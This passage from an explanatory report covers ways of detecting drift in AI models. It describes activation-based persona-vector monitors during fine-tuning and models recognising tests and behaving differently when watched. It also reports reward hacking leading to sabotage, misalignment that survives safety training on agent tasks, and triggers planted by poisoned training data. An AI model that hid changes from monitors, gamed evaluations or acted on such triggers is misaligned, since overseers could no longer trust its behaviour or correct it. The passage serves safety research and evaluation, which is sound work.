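Kaplan's internal readings come from activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Many traits seem to correspond to a direction among these numbers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions of this kind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that they found each vector by comparing activations under prompts that called for a trait with those under prompts that suppressed it. The vectors then predicted how fine-tuning would shift the model's personality. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain description of the trait is enough to extract its vector automatically.

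Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned the idea into an alarm for use during training. They wanted to catch emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, causes harmful behavior on unrelated subjects. For each trait, the method works as follows:

1. Write five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite, and pair each with the same 30 questions.
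2. Record the activations at one layer of the original model, just before it answers. With **h**₊ and **h**₋ for the two averages, the direction is **d** = (**h**₊ − **h**₋) / ‖**h**₊ − **h**₋‖.
3. At each checkpoint, a saved stage of the fine-tuning, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations to get **h**.
4. Calculate **h** · **d**, which measures how far the model lies along the direction, and subtract the value from before fine-tuning.

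Each checkpoint gets one number for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs with known results, converts these numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flags any checkpoint whose predicted rate is above 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using training data it had not seen. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% but wrongly flagged 25.5%. The choice of statistical model also mattered, since a simple linear model using the same seven numbers missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%.

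Any fine-tuning moves the activations, so the team also trained on matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers about extreme sports. For two of the models, harmless training moved the readings 65–72% as far as harmful training did. The monitor still separated the two kinds of training well, with 6.2% missed and 0.9% wrongly flagged, because it uses the pattern across all seven traits and not just the distance. Kaplan's results show why relying on one reading is risky. Training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful advice, but it did not make the model's answers more self-interested.

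The monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged a problem at the same checkpoint at which the answers became misaligned, and in the other eight it was early as often as late. It also transferred poorly to some new settings. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before the team refitted it and 16.4% of them afterward. It was unreliable on models already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

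All these methods need access to the model's activations, which an operator has when running an open model but not as a customer of a hosted one. The refund shop could use these methods only if it hosted the model itself, and it would then also need a matched harmless training run for comparison.

### When test questions give the wrong answer

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does with customers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. The model might behave well because it is being checked, or badly because it has detected that the situation is simulated.

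Models can easily recognize tests. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It answered yes for 99–100% of transcripts from standard evaluations and for 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT use. Models don't always mention that they have recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that activations in all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones at least moderately well.

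Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two experiments that added or removed thoughts about being tested. This changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers of open models in the other. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, rated 6 out of 7 on average, but the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more and no less drift than the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but not about a model that deliberately hides a change.

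Test questions can also miss drift when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and had become misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after further safety training on chat-style prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks. The models may simply have learned to behave well in the kind of conversation used in the safety training.

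The original misalignment may depend on the models and training used. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. The models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only some of the time.

Dubiński and colleagues deliberately produced a similar gap by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% of the same questions when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Another copy, trained on recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip. An evaluator who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to test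 prompts about fishing.

### What real logs add, and what they still miss

A real log includes conversations about fishing if customers ask about it. It also includes agent tasks in the proportions customers request, run at the reasoning setting actually in use. Few of these conversations look like tests. The log is therefore the better basis for an equivalence test on common behavior, provided that the shop compares similar inputs and has checked its judge.

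A log can't show how the agent would behave in circumstances that haven't arisen. If the shop used high reasoning effort all spring, its records contain no evidence about the low setting it plans to use during the Christmas rush. Rare failures are also likely to be missing. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. To check untried settings and rare failures, the shop needs test questions that create the relevant circumstances.

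The sample may also omit some real use. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and all API use, so their estimates best describe the remaining traffic. Their graders read the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, but the researchers warn that future models may reason less openly. A log of polite replies and correct refunds would look the same whether the agent was trustworthy or was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

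The shop should therefore state the conditions along with its conclusion. It might report that between the first and second quarters, at the high reasoning setting, the violation rate on refunds changed by less than half a percentage point, and that the judge found no threats in 3,000 independent sessions.
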